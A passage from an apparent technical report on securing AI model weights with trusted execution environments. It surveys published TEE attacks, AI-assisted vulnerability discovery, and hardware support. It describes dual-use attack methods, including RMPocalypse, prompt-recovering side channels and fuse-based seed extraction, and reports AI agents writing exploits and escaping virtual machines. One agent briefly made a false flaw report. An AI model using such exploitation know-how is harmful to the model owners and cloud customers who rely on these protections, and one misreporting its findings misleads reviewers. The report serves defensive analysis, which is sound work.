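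Attestation doesn't protect the customer here. In the researchers' scenario, the customer had verified a correctly configured CVM and given it confidential data before the attack began. The attacker doesn't need a second server, because one host can act as both sender and receiver. The host can start a migration, never complete it, and keep reading pages of memory while the CVM runs. On a model server, those pages could contain the weights as the CVM decrypts them, or the keys it shares with the GPU.

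The flaw affects only CVMs that their owners have made migratable. Google had never enabled live migration in production, so its customers were not exposed. Customers of other providers could check their attestation reports to see whether their CVMs were migratable. Intel fixed the module by adding a state that marks an import as started. The module rejects the set-up function while it is in that state.

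### Attacks on AMD's start-up

AMD's equivalent problems tend to arise when a server switches SEV-SNP on. The protection depends on the reverse map table, which records the owner of every page of memory. The processor checks this table before letting the host write to a page. The table can take up 16 gigabytes on a large server, too much to keep on the chip, so AMD stores it in ordinary memory and relies on it to protect itself along with the rest of memory.

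The table can't protect itself until it is built, so the AMD Security Processor, which also signs attestations, builds it and puts up temporary barriers to keep the main processor cores away from the memory it will occupy. Schlüter and Shinde (2025), in *RMPocalypse*, found that these barriers stop data on its way into memory but do not stop a core from writing to its own cache, the small, fast store where it holds data before sending it to memory.

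A malicious hypervisor can use this gap by writing to the cache while the Security Processor builds the table. Once the barriers are removed, the hypervisor pushes the cached data out to memory. The new protection checks writes before they enter the cache, so it doesn't stop this earlier write. A single eight-byte write to the entry that protects the table is enough, because the attacker can then change any other entry.

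The researchers used this to switch on debug mode in production CVMs, forge attestation values, inject code and restore old processor states. The attack worked on Zen 3, Zen 4 and Zen 5, all the AMD generations that support SEV-SNP. Their project page, *RMPocalypse* (2025), reports that an attacker can extract all of a CVM's secrets with a 100% success rate. They told AMD in February 2025, and AMD had released fixes by the time they published in October, according to The Hacker News (2025).

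SecurityWeek's *RMPocalypse* gives the flaw a severity score of 6.0, which sounds moderate for an attack that defeats the whole product. Severity scores generally fall when an attacker needs administrator rights. That makes sense for most software, but model owners use a TEE because the administrator may be the attacker, so they should read a flaw's description before relying on its score.

Other researchers and AMD have since found more flaws of the same kind. In a bulletin dated 10 February 2026, AMD (2026) lists 11 flaws in SEV-SNP that it fixes through the feature's firmware. One also allowed a privileged attacker to write to the reverse map table during start-up, and another allowed such an attacker to install older firmware.

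Two further attacks from ETH Zurich, which also produced RMPocalypse, exploit the host's control over how data travel inside the chip. Schlüter, Wech and Shinde (2026), in *FABRICKED*, redirected traffic on AMD's internal network so that the Security Processor set up the protection incorrectly without detecting the error. They could then read and write a CVM's memory and forge its attestation reports. Tom's Hardware's *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections with 'Fabricked'* confirms that the attack needs only software. Giersfeld, Schlüter and Shinde (2026), in *BREAKFAST*, changed the addresses of internal devices to make the Security Processor write values they chose.

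The Hacker News reports two more attacks on AMD servers, Mior and Skyfall. Both require control of the hypervisor, and Mior also requires control of the BIOS, the firmware that starts the server. SEV-SNP is supposed to withstand an attacker who controls both.

Several of these attacks share a cause. AMD lets the host control settings that determine where memory traffic goes, even though the Security Processor's protections depend on those settings. AMD can fix each flaw by locking or checking one more setting, but researchers who know the pattern can keep looking for others.

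### What a host can observe without reading memory

A host may learn a CVM's secrets even if the isolation never fails. The host shares the processor's caches with the CVM and manages the CVM's memory, so it can see traces of what the CVM is doing. *TDXRay* (Hornetz, Yavarzadeh and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that combines several such traces to record which parts of its memory an Intel CVM uses, and in what order.

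Part of the tool relies on an Intel memory-management function, which the host uses to block the CVM's access to a range of pages. When the CVM tries to access a blocked page, the processor stops it and reports the page to the host. The host records the page, unblocks it and lets the CVM continue until it reaches another blocked page. This produces a list of pages, each usually four kilobytes in size, in the order the CVM accessed them.

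The host gets finer detail from the cache by trying to read a 64-byte block of the CVM's memory. The hardware returns no useful data, but the time the attempt takes reveals whether the CVM has recently used that block.

An ordered list of memory locations can be enough to reconstruct a prompt. Before a language model processes text, a program called a tokenizer splits the text into words and word fragments and looks up a number for each in a table. Different words are stored at different places in the table, so a host that knows the layout can work out the words by watching which places the tokenizer reads.

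Hornetz and colleagues recovered prompts in this way from a single recording, with an average similarity to the original text of 91.5% for Meta's Llama 3.2 and 94.2% for Google's Gemma 3. A confidential GPU would not prevent this, since tokenizers typically run on the CPU. The researchers reduced noise by holding the processor's clock speed constant and giving each CVM a single virtual processor. Recordings from a busy commercial server would probably be noisier.

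Cryptographic keys are vulnerable too. A host can single-step a CVM, interrupting it after every instruction to track its progress very precisely. *TDXploit* describes a way around Intel's defence against this, which allows one step every 3.7 milliseconds. The paper also includes a cache attack that recovered an encryption key after observing 8,986 encryptions by a program whose memory accesses depended on the key. A weight-decryption key would be at risk if the developer used such a program.

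AMD's *SNPeek* (2026) describes a comparable open-source toolkit for AMD hardware. It records side-channel traces on production SEV-SNP machines and uses statistics and machine learning to estimate how much a program leaks. A developer could use it to test a model server before deployment, but it could also help an attacker find leaks.

### Why the vendors call this out of scope

AMD says that the techniques in SNPeek are known and documented, and that AMD's published threat model excludes them. AMD's *TDXRay* (2026) takes the same position on the techniques Hornetz and colleagues used against Intel. In both cases, AMD advises developers to write constant-time code and avoid memory accesses that depend on secrets. Intel's *TDXRay* (2026), which responds to the attack on Intel's product, also says that developers can prevent the leak with software inside the TEE.

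The vendors' advice is reasonable for cryptographic software, where developers have written constant-time code for years and there is a limited amount of it to get right. But a model server also relies on ordinary components, such as a tokenizer that looks words up in a table, and the engineer who installs one has little reason to think of it as security software. The advice also shifts the work to thousands of developers, most of whom cannot measure whether they have succeeded.

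Hornetz and colleagues show, however, that the advice can be followed. They built a tokenizer whose memory accesses do not depend on the text, and they consider its overhead acceptable. This protects one stage of the service, but other parts that handle the prompt on the CPU, such as a filter for forbidden words, would need the same treatment. The researchers conclude that only hardware changes can eliminate the cache leaks entirely.

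Vendors have made some of these changes without accepting responsibility for the whole problem. On Zen 5, AMD hides a CVM's ciphertext from the hypervisor and no longer lets the host read performance counters that reveal what the CVM is doing. Intel's TDX returns a fixed pattern instead of the ciphertext when the host tries to read a CVM's memory.

### Stealing weights through software

The side channels above threaten prompts and keys more than weights. They reveal which memory locations a program uses but not their contents, and a model mostly reads its weights in the same order whatever their values.

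Ciphertext reveals more about weights. On AMD processors without ciphertext hiding, the hypervisor can read a CVM's encrypted memory. The encryption is deterministic, so the hypervisor can exploit repeated ciphertexts just as an interposer does from outside the chip. In *HyperTheft* (2024), Yuan and colleagues used the pattern of changing ciphertexts while neural networks ran inside TEEs to produce weights that behave much like the originals. They did not need a dictionary of every possible weight.

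Later papers have extended this line of attack. *CipherSteal*, a 2025 paper by Yuan and colleagues that Shen and Qin list, uses ciphertext side channels to steal a protected network's input data instead of its weights. *Heracles* (Schlüter, Wech and Shinde, 2025) gives the hypervisor a more active role in a chosen-plaintext attack on SEV-SNP, in which the attacker compares the secret's ciphertext with ciphertexts of values he has picked. AMD's encryption produces different ciphertexts for the same data at different addresses, but the hypervisor can move encrypted pages around in memory, and the attack exploits this.

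*HyperTheft* is less of a threat to a large model today because newer processors hide the ciphertext from the hypervisor. Large models also do most of their arithmetic on the GPU, where a host watching the CPU's memory cannot follow it. Neither protection applies to a smaller model that runs entirely on an older AMD processor.

Using a GPU adds more hardware and firmware that could contain flaws. Outsiders can't easily judge how likely such flaws are, because NVIDIA publishes so little about how the isolation works that Gu and colleagues had to reconstruct parts of it themselves.

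But an attacker may not need a flaw in the GPU, because the weights pass through the CVM first. If the host can put the CVM into debug mode, as it could with the TDX migration flaw or RMPocalypse, it can copy the weights from there. All the attacks on CVMs therefore threaten confidential GPU servers too.

### How a repair reaches the key service

Vendors can fix most of these flaws with new firmware, but the fix protects a model only if the key service can distinguish updated servers from vulnerable ones. The vendor therefore raises the component's security version number with the fix. Attestations from updated servers include the new number, and the key service rejects any lower number. Intel calls this process TCB recovery.

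Deploying a fix takes months. Intel delivered corrected TDX modules between September and December 2025, and the flaws became public on 10 February 2026. Intel planned to start TCB recovery only after that date. Swidowski and colleagues give two reasons for the wait. Each cloud provider needs several months to test the update, because changing such a privileged component can disrupt a cloud. Customers also need time to change their attestation policies, since a policy that does not recognise the new version can shut down their service.

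AMD's schedule for the flaws in its February bulletin was similar. It had released firmware for its main server processors by early July 2025, seven months before it described the flaws in public. Such a delay protects customers as long as nobody else finds the flaw first. The Mior and Skyfall attacks, by contrast, are already public, and operators who depend on the full platform firmware will have to wait for it. AMD lists the first fixes for both with a date of 12 August, but it does not plan to give server makers that firmware until November for Skyfall and December for Mior.

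A key service may also rely on outdated evidence. If the operator loads a processor patch while the server is running, Intel's attestations do not reflect it until the component that signs them restarts. The CVM receives no notice that it should request a new attestation, or that a migration has changed the platform beneath it. A badly written migration policy could even move a CVM from a patched server to a vulnerable one. The developer can reduce this risk by requiring fresh attestations at regular intervals, but the key service cannot take back a key it has already released.

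**Refusing old versions can cause outages.** Once a key service raises its minimum version, every server still running an older one loses access to the weights the next time it restarts. A developer that rents its servers cannot install the update itself, and may have to choose between an outage and a few more weeks of exposure. It may be tempted to keep accepting the old version, but then an attacker who controls a host has no reason to update it, because the vulnerable server still receives keys.

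### A flaw that updates cannot repair

TCB recovery assumes that a broken server cannot pass itself off as a repaired one. Shen and Qin showed that this assumption fails on AMD's EPYC 7003 processors, the first generation with SEV-SNP.

As a safeguard, AMD's chips derive their signing keys from a secret root seed through a chain of hashes. A chip hashes the seed more times for older firmware versions, so someone who steals one version's key can calculate the keys for older versions but not newer ones.

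The researchers first used a flaw in the chip's built-in start-up code, which AMD had briefly acknowledged in 2021. That code is part of the silicon, so AMD cannot change it, and the EPYC 7003 does not prevent an attacker from reinstalling old firmware. The researchers could therefore run their own code on the Security Processor of an up-to-date server. This alone gained them little, because they could get only the key for the old firmware version, as AMD intended, and a key service that required newer firmware would have rejected them.

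Researchers also found that the AMD chip stops software from reading the fuses that hold the root seed, but not from writing to them. Each fuse stores one bit, which software can change from 0 to 1 but never back. The researchers set one fuse to 1, restarted the server and checked whether its signing key had changed. If it had, the bit was originally a 0; otherwise it was already a 1. Repeating this for all 256 bits reveals the whole seed, which lets an attacker forge an attestation for any firmware version, including versions AMD has not yet released.

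The attacker must be able to rewrite the server's firmware, which an administrator can do remotely through the server's management controller. The researchers tested the attack on one processor model, the EPYC 7413. Their method of gaining access does not work on Zen 4 and Zen 5, where the start-up code also checks the firmware after decrypting it.

AMD said in April 2026 that it saw no need to act, because the attack depends on a flaw it had already disclosed. This answer is weak because AMD's remedy for the earlier flaw was to raise the version number and rely on the chain of hashes to contain the damage, and the new attack breaks the chain. A developer who takes the result seriously has to stop releasing keys to EPYC 7003 servers, whatever version they report. A list of approved machines would stop a thief who uses his own server, but not an administrator who extracts the seed from a server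 on the list.

### Poor design or effective review

Intel treats a long list of flaws as a sign that its process works. Valamehr argues that no product can be completely secure and that more outside scrutiny makes a product stronger. This argument has considerable merit, because a product with no published flaws may simply be one that nobody has examined. Intel invited Google to look for flaws and fixed all five vulnerabilities before anyone published them. AMD's own staff found all 11 SEV-SNP firmware flaws in its February bulletin. Google found no sign that anyone had exploited the TDX vulnerabilities against its customers.

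The number of flaws found can't settle the matter because it depends so heavily on how hard people look. It is more informative to ask which flaws a review found that an earlier one missed, and whether the same part of a design keeps failing.

Microsoft and Intel had already reviewed version 1.5 of the TDX module, with live migration, and reported several vulnerabilities. Google's team still found another that gives the host complete access to a confidential virtual machine. The module's source code was public at the time, so an attacker could have studied it too. A further review might well find another serious flaw.

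AMD's start-up procedure failed in RMPocalypse, in Fabricked and in a flaw listed in AMD's own bulletin, which suggests a weakness in the design as well as coding errors. Of the 11 firmware flaws in the February bulletin, five affect the EPYC 7003 series and ten affect the EPYC 9005, the newest. AMD may have searched its latest product harder, but a developer can't assume that the latest generation has fewer flaws.

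Both companies could make their products easier to defend. Swidowski and colleagues recommend that Intel write the module in a language such as Rust, which prevents many memory errors. That would have prevented some of the lesser bugs, though probably not the migration flaw, which was a logic error. They also recommend letting operators switch off unused features for a whole server and prove through attestation that those features are off. At present, every customer's security depends on code for features that many of them never use, and the module grows with each release.

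Based on this record, a developer should expect researchers to publish a complete software-only break of one of the two main CPU TEEs at least once a year, and should expect some months to pass before every server is patched. It can prepare by keeping migration off and having a second processor type ready to take over the service. It should also protect the hypervisor as carefully as it would without a TEE, since an intruder must take control of the host before exploiting any of these flaws.

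## Attackers assisted by capable AI

Small teams of specialists found most of the software flaws in TEEs, often after months of work. If AI models can do much of that work, more attackers will be able to find such flaws, possibly faster than chip makers can fix them. Models already find real flaws in code that TEEs depend on. But it appears that no one has publicly tested whether a capable model can steal a secret from a running TEE, so the evidence comes from that code and from ordinary software.

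### Google's use of Gemini on Intel TDX

The most direct evidence is Google's 2025 review of Intel's TDX module, in which Swidowski and colleagues tested how well Google's Gemini models find flaws. The module suited the test because it relies on almost no outside code and has a separate source file for each function that a host or virtual machine can call.

The team first looked for Spectre gadgets. A typical gadget checks that a number from the caller is within bounds, then uses it to read memory. Through speculative execution, the processor may start the read before the check has finished, leaving traces of data beyond the bounds. Current processors have no hardware fix, so programmers have to find each gadget and insert an instruction that makes the processor wait.

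The researchers described these conditions to a slower, more capable Gemini model and gave it one function at a time, with the matching part of Intel's specification. A faster Gemini model then summarised the answers. Analysing the 97 functions took about five hours and produced about 200 reports, which the team spent about three days sorting.

Almost half of the reports were duplicates. Dozens more concerned loops that would be hard to exploit in practice, and several described leaks of memory that the attacker could already read. In others, the structure of the data already enforced the limit that Gemini had flagged as bypassable. Of the 16 gadgets that remained, Intel had already fixed nine. Five were new, and Intel acknowledged that they affected security. The other two do not work on current hardware, which the team learned after failing to exploit one of them.

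Only about one report in 40 led to a new flaw, but five hours of computing and three days of sorting were enough to find five new gadgets in code that Microsoft and Intel had already reviewed together. Gemini also found nine gadgets that Intel had fixed, which suggests that it can recognise real ones, but nobody knows how many it missed.

Gemini was less effective at finding memory corruption and logic errors, which required following an attacker's input through every check in the code. Many of its reports were plausible but wrong, with mistakes a human reviewer might also have made, so they took a long time to check. It also made basic mistakes, such as overlooking a bounds check right before the line it flagged. Gemini seldom changed its answer when the team questioned a reported flaw in the same session, so the team sent each report to fresh sessions and compared their verdicts. Swidowski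 and colleagues do not say how many real memory errors they found this way, and their account of the AI work does not credit Gemini with finding the migration flaw, the most serious of the review.

Gemini 2.5 Pro was more helpful once a person had spotted a pattern. While comparing two versions of the module, the reviewers noticed a short assembly routine that changed a processor register without declaring the change to the compiler. The compiler could then generate code that wrongly relied on the register's old value. The reviewers and Gemini checked the module's other assembly routines and found similar omissions in several.

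Most of the limits that the team reports concern information Gemini lacked:

- TDX treats the host as an attacker, which is unusual, so Gemini kept reporting functions that let a host damage its own memory.
- The code depends on hardware behaviour that the prompts did not always describe.
- The source code came to just over a million tokens, slightly more than Gemini 2.5 Pro could read at once, even without the specification.
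- The module has its own way of mapping memory, which Gemini sometimes treated as an ordinary one, and so it reported errors that could not occur.
- Gemini could not try out its suspicions on a TDX server, because the team did most of the AI work before it had built its testing tools.

These were 2025 models, and a better model or set-up could remove most of the limits. The older tools in the same review did not do well either. Frama-C, which analyses C code mathematically, flagged several memory errors, all false alarms.

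### AI review of root-of-trust firmware

A system from November 2026 addresses several of these limits. *Mjolnir* (MacDonald, Lundin and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents on roots of trust, the small chips or parts of chips that verify firmware when a machine starts and sign its attestations. The targets came from three open-source projects: Caliptra (built into data-centre chips), OpenTitan (shipped in Chromebooks) and OpenPRoT. A flaw in a root of trust can let an attacker extract keys or forge attestations. If the flaw is in the circuitry or the built-in start-up code, the manufacturer cannot repair it after production.

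One agent first surveys the project and summarises its trust boundaries and deliberate safeguards. Other agents then examine one source file each, using a threat model of at most 90 lines that describes what an attacker controls. A reviewing agent tries to reject each finding. For each finding it does not reject, another agent writes a test that triggers the flaw in the project's own simulator or test system. An automatic check confirms that this agent changed only test files, so that it cannot fake a flaw by weakening the code.

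In a test of what it misses, the system found 17 of 34 known bugs in Caliptra's core firmware with Google's Gemini 4 Argon and 10 with the smaller Gemini 3.8 Flash. The best single-agent alternative found 12 and 7 with the same models. All 34 bugs were fixed after the models' training data ended. The test covered logic errors as well as memory errors, since 15 of the bugs involved missing permission checks, faulty authentication or signature checks, or time-of-check to time-of-use errors like the TDX migration flaw.

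The project maintainers also confirmed that 64 findings were previously unknown bugs. On one part of Caliptra, the maintainers judged findings without knowing which system had produced them, and accepted 83% to 100% of Mjolnir's, depending on the model. Google's reviewers had to discard most of Gemini's reports by hand, whereas Mjolnir discards most weak reports before a person sees them.

The 64 bugs that MacDonald and colleagues count include missing safeguards that matter only to an attacker who also has some other capability. They also include flaws that make the component unavailable, and confidential computing does not guarantee availability, so not every bug is a way to steal a key. The AI agents worked with source code, simulators and tests, and did not attack a deployed chip. Even so, attestation can depend on this code, and the agents found many flaws in it that its maintainers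 had missed.

### Tests on ordinary software

AI models can also turn flaws in ordinary software into working attacks. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, announced in April 2026, was much better at this than Anthropic's previous model, Opus 4.6. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, gave models flaws in Firefox's JavaScript engine and asked for working exploits. Opus 4.6 succeeded twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview succeeded 181 times. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits*, write that the model's ability to combine partial exploits into a complete attack worried them most.

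Anthropic was testing its own product, and when it published, more than 99% of the flaws it had found were still unpatched and therefore secret. Jericho (2026), in *Anthropic, Mythos, and the Dark Reality No One Is Talking About*, objected that models still invent vulnerabilities, so people have to check every claim. Anthropic did hire experts to check reports, and their severity ratings exactly matched the model's in 89% of the 198 reports they reviewed. Some evidence also comes from outside the company. The chip-technology company Arteris reports in *AI-Accelerated Vulnerability Discovery* that Mythos was the first model to complete a simulated 32-step network takeover built by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models.

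Results on virtual machines matter most for TEEs, because every software attack in the previous section starts from control of the host. An engineer describes one such test in Trail of Bits' *VMs won't contain cyber-capable agents* (2026). He asked OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Cyber to break out of a virtual machine on his own computer, which ran the common Linux virtualisation programs QEMU and KVM. He counts three successes:

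1. The agent found that the host's kernel had a flaw disclosed a few weeks earlier. No public exploit existed, so it wrote one, which crashed the host instead of escaping cleanly.
2. After he updated the kernel, the agent combined two flaws in a networking library. One was public, and the library's developers had fixed the other without labelling it a security problem.
3. After he rebuilt QEMU and the library from the latest source code, the agent worked for about 12 hours and escaped with a chain of four flaws, three of them previously unknown.

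His main job was to restart the machine when the agent crashed it. The computer was an easier target than a well-run cloud server because he used an old Linux release and had turned off the kernel's protections against processor flaws. The agent also attacked Firecracker, a virtualisation program designed to have very little code. The agent crashed the machine again but did not escape.

The security firm Calif reports that Claude needed only a handful of prompts to find another way to escape from a virtual machine to its host through QEMU. The flaws were in QEMU's virtual graphics device, so the result is not evidence about NVIDIA's drivers or GPU firmware, for which no comparable public test appears to exist. Mythos Preview found a flaw in a virtual machine monitor written in a memory-safe language. The flaw let a virtual machine write to the host's memory, but Mythos Preview could not build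 a working exploit from it.

A virtual machine escape goes from a virtual machine to its host, the opposite direction from an attack on a TEE. A criminal who rents a virtual machine on the same server as a model would have to escape to the host and then exploit a flaw in the TEE. A dishonest cloud administrator already controls the host, so an escape gains them nothing.

### Which parts of an attack become faster

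AI probably saves attackers the most time on reading. The TDX module's interface, Intel's manuals and the module's source code are too long for one person to keep in mind, and a flaw may depend on how two distant parts interact. Google's reviewers used NotebookLM, an AI tool that answers questions about a set of documents, to search this material. Keeping source code secret also protects less than it did. Carlini and colleagues had Mythos Preview reconstruct plausible source code from compiled programs and then find flaws in those programs, including firmware flaws that gave full control of smartphones. NVIDIA's undocumented GPU firmware could become easier to study in the same way.

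AI also speeds up the search for variants of a known mistake, as Gemini's work on the assembly routines suggests. This may be a particular problem for AMD, whose host-controlled memory settings have already led to several related attacks.

Attackers can also start from a vendor's patch, which shows them where the flaw was. Axios' *Anthropic's Mythos can exploit new flaws in hours* (2026) reports that Anthropic gave Mythos patches for 21 flaws in the Windows kernel. The model produced its first demonstration of a flaw within 31 minutes and used 18 of the 21 flaws to crash the system. It also wrote eight distinct exploits, the slowest of which took about 5.7 hours.

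Models need more help to write side-channel attacks, because the code can look correct and still leak nothing. In *uGen*, Dipta, Tiemann and colleagues (2026) asked models to write known attacks on processors, for defenders to use in testing their own systems. They gave Qwen3-Coder, an open-weight model, ten attempts at a Spectre attack on one ARM processor in each of four set-ups. An attempt succeeded if it recovered at least half of the secret.

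A single agent with tools for measuring the hardware never succeeded. It put instructions in the wrong order and often attributed the failure to the processor's defences. Giving it reference notes on the attack raised its success rate to 50%. The full system, which added a second agent to check the first one's work, reached 70%, but the same two agents reached only 10% without the measuring tools. With a different model, Claude Sonnet 4, the full system succeeded up to 100% of the time, and one working attack cost $1.25 and took under four minutes to produce.

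All three models in the study date from 2024 or 2025, so current models may need less help. But Dipta and colleagues reproduced known attacks on test programs and did not discover a new leak in a TEE. Someone also has to interpret the leaks that an attack records. *LLM agents security duality* describes AgentSCA, a system that writes measurement scripts for physical side-channel attacks and improves them using statistics from each run. A similar tool might shorten the analysis of traffic recorded by an interposer, though someone would still have to install the interposer.

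Carlini and colleagues distinguish defences that make an attack tedious from hard barriers that make it impossible, and expect AI to weaken the tedious ones most. A complicated interface or missing documentation only slows an attacker down. The counter that protects TDX migrations is a hard barrier, because even a capable model cannot make the counter repeat much sooner. Strong encryption is also a hard barrier, but the software that performs it may have flaws. Mythos Preview found flaws in popular cryptographic libraries, some of which would let an attacker forge certificates or decrypt communications. A CVM relies on such software when it requests the key to the weights.

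AI helps less with physical work. *No, Your Tools Are Not Enough* (2026) describes agents that searched for flaws in the firmware of small devices. One asked the researchers to buy equipment for intercepting Bluetooth traffic. In another case, an agent reported a Bluetooth encryption flaw because the firmware contained blank keys. It withdrew the claim only after a person made it check how the device behaved.

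An attacker who wants to attach an interposer still has to get into the building and open the right server. AI might help write messages to win over an employee, but a person still has to take the risk. The most capable states, which the draft SL5 standard is meant to stop, already combine insiders and physical intrusion with software attacks. AI therefore probably helps criminal groups catch up with states more in software attacks than in physical access.

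AI-assisted attacks affect the security level at which confidential computing should be required. RAND introduced it at SL4 partly because state attackers hold stocks of unknown flaws. Anthropic found several dozen flaws in the OpenBSD operating system with a thousand AI runs that cost less than $20,000 in total. Many criminal groups could afford that. If they can now find their own ways into the host, isolating the weights from it becomes worthwhile at SL3 too. These groups may also learn to attack the isolation, so developers would have to adopt TEEs earlier and rely on each one less.

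### What defenders gain

Defenders can use the same models and often have better access to the product. Intel and AMD have source code and design files that outsiders lack, and they can search a chip's design for flaws and fix any they find before manufacturing it. Mjolnir already works this way in three root-of-trust projects, where it scanned more than 800 proposed code changes in four months.

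The chip makers' own plans are less clear. In Valamehr's account of the TDX review, Intel Fellow Simon Johnson says Intel is considering how to use many of Google's techniques in its own product checks. Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave selected companies early access to Mythos Preview so that they could repair important software before similar models became widely available. Anthropic (2026) lists Amazon Web Services, Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA among the launch partners, but not Intel or AMD.

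In five runs of Mjolnir with Gemini 3.8 Flash, 16 of the 25 issues that the researchers matched by location appeared in only one run. An attacker who scans the same code with the same model could easily find something that the vendor's scan missed. Vendors should repeat their scans, preferably with several models. They should also keep some human review, because Mjolnir's own reviewing agents wrongly dismissed eight of the 18 known bugs that its file-by-file search had found.

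Defenders are also slowed by work that people have to do. A vendor has to confirm each report, write a repair that breaks nothing else and persuade customers to install it, whereas an attacker needs only one flaw that works and can ignore false alarms. Automatic demonstrations of a flaw, like Mjolnir's, save some of that work. A cloud company also cannot hand the design of its defences to a chatbot, because AI agents advising on TEEs may overstate what an attestation proves, misplace the trust boundary or recommend protections that do not exist (Mukherjee, 2026).

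Formal verification could give defenders a more lasting advantage. It proves mathematically that a program follows a stated rule for every possible input, so an attacker can't find an exception by searching longer. AI could reduce the work by drafting the proofs, and any step it made up would do little harm because a separate checking program would reject it.

But proof is difficult for the TDX module, which is written in C and works directly with hardware. Swidowski and colleagues recommend Rust, and would also like Intel to let other companies write their own versions of the module, so that those companies could choose the language and the checking tools. Even in Rust, programs that control hardware need some sections where the language's protections do not apply, and Mythos Preview found its flaw in the memory-safe virtual machine monitor in such a section. A proof covers only the rules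 someone has stated, so it would have caught the TDX migration flaw only if those rules had forbidden any change to a CVM's attributes after the check.

Other changes would limit the damage from flaws that remain. The TDX module reaches the private memory of CVMs through the same range of addresses as its own data, so a memory error may expose both. Swidowski and colleagues suggest confining most memory accesses to a smaller region and keeping the migration keys outside it. An attacker who found such an error would then usually get only the module's internal records. They expect the change to reduce speed somewhat and say it needs more testing.

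Carlini and colleagues expect AI to help defenders more than attackers in the long run, as fuzzing (feeding programs random input to find bugs) did, but warn that attackers could be ahead during the transition. That is plausible for TEEs, whose vendors can check new products before release but still have to protect servers sold years ago.

### How patch delays change the race

A calculation with invented rates shows why the transition could be dangerous. Suppose attackers find a given flaw at a rate of 0.1 a year, and a repair takes half a year to reach every server after defenders find the flaw. The chance that attackers also find it during that half-year is 1 − e^(−0.1 × 0.5), or about 5%. If AI makes the attackers ten times faster, their rate rises to 1 a year and the chance to 1 − e^(−1 × 0.5), or about 39%.

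The table shows the chance that attackers find at least one flaw before the repair arrives, for different delays and numbers of flaws, assuming that they find each flaw independently.

| Flaws awaiting repair | Time to repair | Attackers without AI | Attackers ten times faster |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | Half a year | 5% | 39% |
| One | One month | 0.8% | 8% |
| Five | Half a year | 22% | 92% |
| Five | One month | 4% | 34% |

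Defenders can use AI too, but this cancels out the attackers' gain only if it speeds up repairs as much as it speeds up the search for flaws. Suppose that, before AI, defenders find the flaw at a rate of 0.4 a year. Attackers then have a 20% chance of finding it first, and about a 24% chance of finding it before the half-year repair is complete. If AI makes both sides ten times faster at finding flaws, attackers still have a 20% chance of being first, but their chance of finding the flaw before the repair is complete rises to about 51%, because the repair takes as long as before. That chance returns to 24% only if repairs also become ten times faster and reach every server in about 18 days.

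These numbers cannot be used to predict anything about a real TEE. An attacker who finds a flaw still has to exploit it, and an outside attacker also has to take over the host. The constant rate is also unrealistic, because attackers will work much faster once they can study the repair. Anyone who obtained the corrected TDX module in the months before Intel described the flaws could have compared it with the old version, and AI makes that comparison easier.

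The recent TDX and AMD repairs took roughly half a year. AI can help write a repair but may do little to speed up the testing and policy changes that follow. Providers and developers could save more time by rehearsing updates, keeping spare servers ready and agreeing on new attestation values in advance. As soon as a developer learns of a serious flaw, it could also withhold its most valuable weights from unrepaired servers and accept reduced service.

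Code size matters because more code usually contains more flaws. The table shows that five flaws repaired within a month are almost as dangerous as one flaw that stays open for half a year. Removing unused features such as live migration reduces the number of flaws, including those nobody has found yet. The failed attack on Firecracker supports this approach, though one failure on one machine is weak evidence. The SL5 draft by Thiergart and colleagues takes the approach furthest. It would allow only the minimum necessary software on machines with direct access to the weights, and would physically limit how fast data can leave those machines, which would slow a theft even if AI found a way through the software.

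### A test on a real TEE

The most useful experiment would give a current AI model full control of a host running an up-to-date confidential virtual machine. The virtual machine would hold a random secret in place of the weights. The model would have the public source code and manuals, a fixed budget and the ability to restart the server after a crash. It would succeed if it obtained the secret or forged an attestation that a normal key service accepted.

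Google's TDXplore toolkit already provides much of what such a test needs. It lets a researcher call the TDX module's functions from simple scripts, put a virtual machine into unusual states and try attacks on real hardware. Gemini did not have feedback from such trials in 2025, and uGen's results suggest how much difference it can make.

A single failure to break the module would prove little, so the testers should also run the model against an older version whose flaws became public after the model's training data ended. If the model found those flaws but could not break the current version, its failure would be more reassuring. Testers could then repeat the experiment on a version without live migration to measure the benefit of smaller code, and give a second team the same model and budget to find and repair flaws. Developers most need to know whether that team can get its repairs onto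 every server before the attacking model obtains the secret.

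## Older and unsupported hardware

Many of the accelerators that run AI models lack the circuits needed for confidential computing, so their owners can't switch it on. A developer that wants to protect its weights everywhere has to know what each of its machines supports and decide how to use those that fall short.

### What each generation supports

NVIDIA's GPUs appear to be the only accelerators with a TEE of their own. Jang concluded this in *Confidential Computing for AI Workloads* in early 2026, based on public documentation on the chips that leading US developers use. NVIDIA introduced the feature with its Hopper generation, shipped it in July 2023 and made it generally available in 2024.

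| Accelerator | Own TEE | Attestation | Protection of its memory | Encryption between accelerators |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA before Hopper | No | No | No, apart from a limited trial on Ampere | No |
| NVIDIA Hopper (H100, H200) | Yes | Yes | Access controls keep the host out | No |
| NVIDIA Blackwell (B200, B300) | Yes | Yes | Access controls keep the host out | Yes, for up to eight GPUs |
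| NVIDIA Rubin (Vera Rubin NVL72) | Yes | Yes | Yes, according to NVIDIA | Yes, across a rack of 72 GPUs |
| AMD Instinct | No | The CPU can authenticate the GPU | None reported | None reported |
| Google TPU | No | None reported, though TPUv7 has a root of trust | None reported | None reported |
| AWS Trainium and Inferentia | No | Covers the host's software | None reported | None reported |

The NVIDIA rows are based on the company's own documentation. The other three are based on Jang's survey, which would have missed any feature a company had not made public.

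Blackwell owners still need to check whether their exact product is supported. NVIDIA's *Supported Platforms*, a list for running protected containers, includes B200 servers with one or several GPUs, but includes the RTX PRO 6000 only with one GPU per virtual machine. NVIDIA's *Release Notes* show that the B300 was added to the list in a later release. The list omits GB300 racks, which connect 72 Blackwell GPUs to NVIDIA's Grace CPUs, although Supermicro's *Secure AI* advertises these racks together with confidential computing. A buyer should ask to see a working attestation from the exact configuration before relying on it.

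Rubin is not on the container list either, although NVIDIA elsewhere lists it as a supported platform. NVIDIA's *Hardware (Host) and Platform Software Requirements* warns that support changes quickly and that customers should check the current compatibility matrix.

The server's CPU matters as much as the GPU, because the GPU's protection on Hopper and Blackwell works only with a CVM on a suitable Intel or AMD processor.

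| Server CPU | TEE | Status with NVIDIA's confidential GPUs |
|---|---|---|
| AMD EPYC 7003 (Milan) | SEV-SNP | Supported |
| AMD EPYC 9004 (Genoa) | SEV-SNP | Supported |
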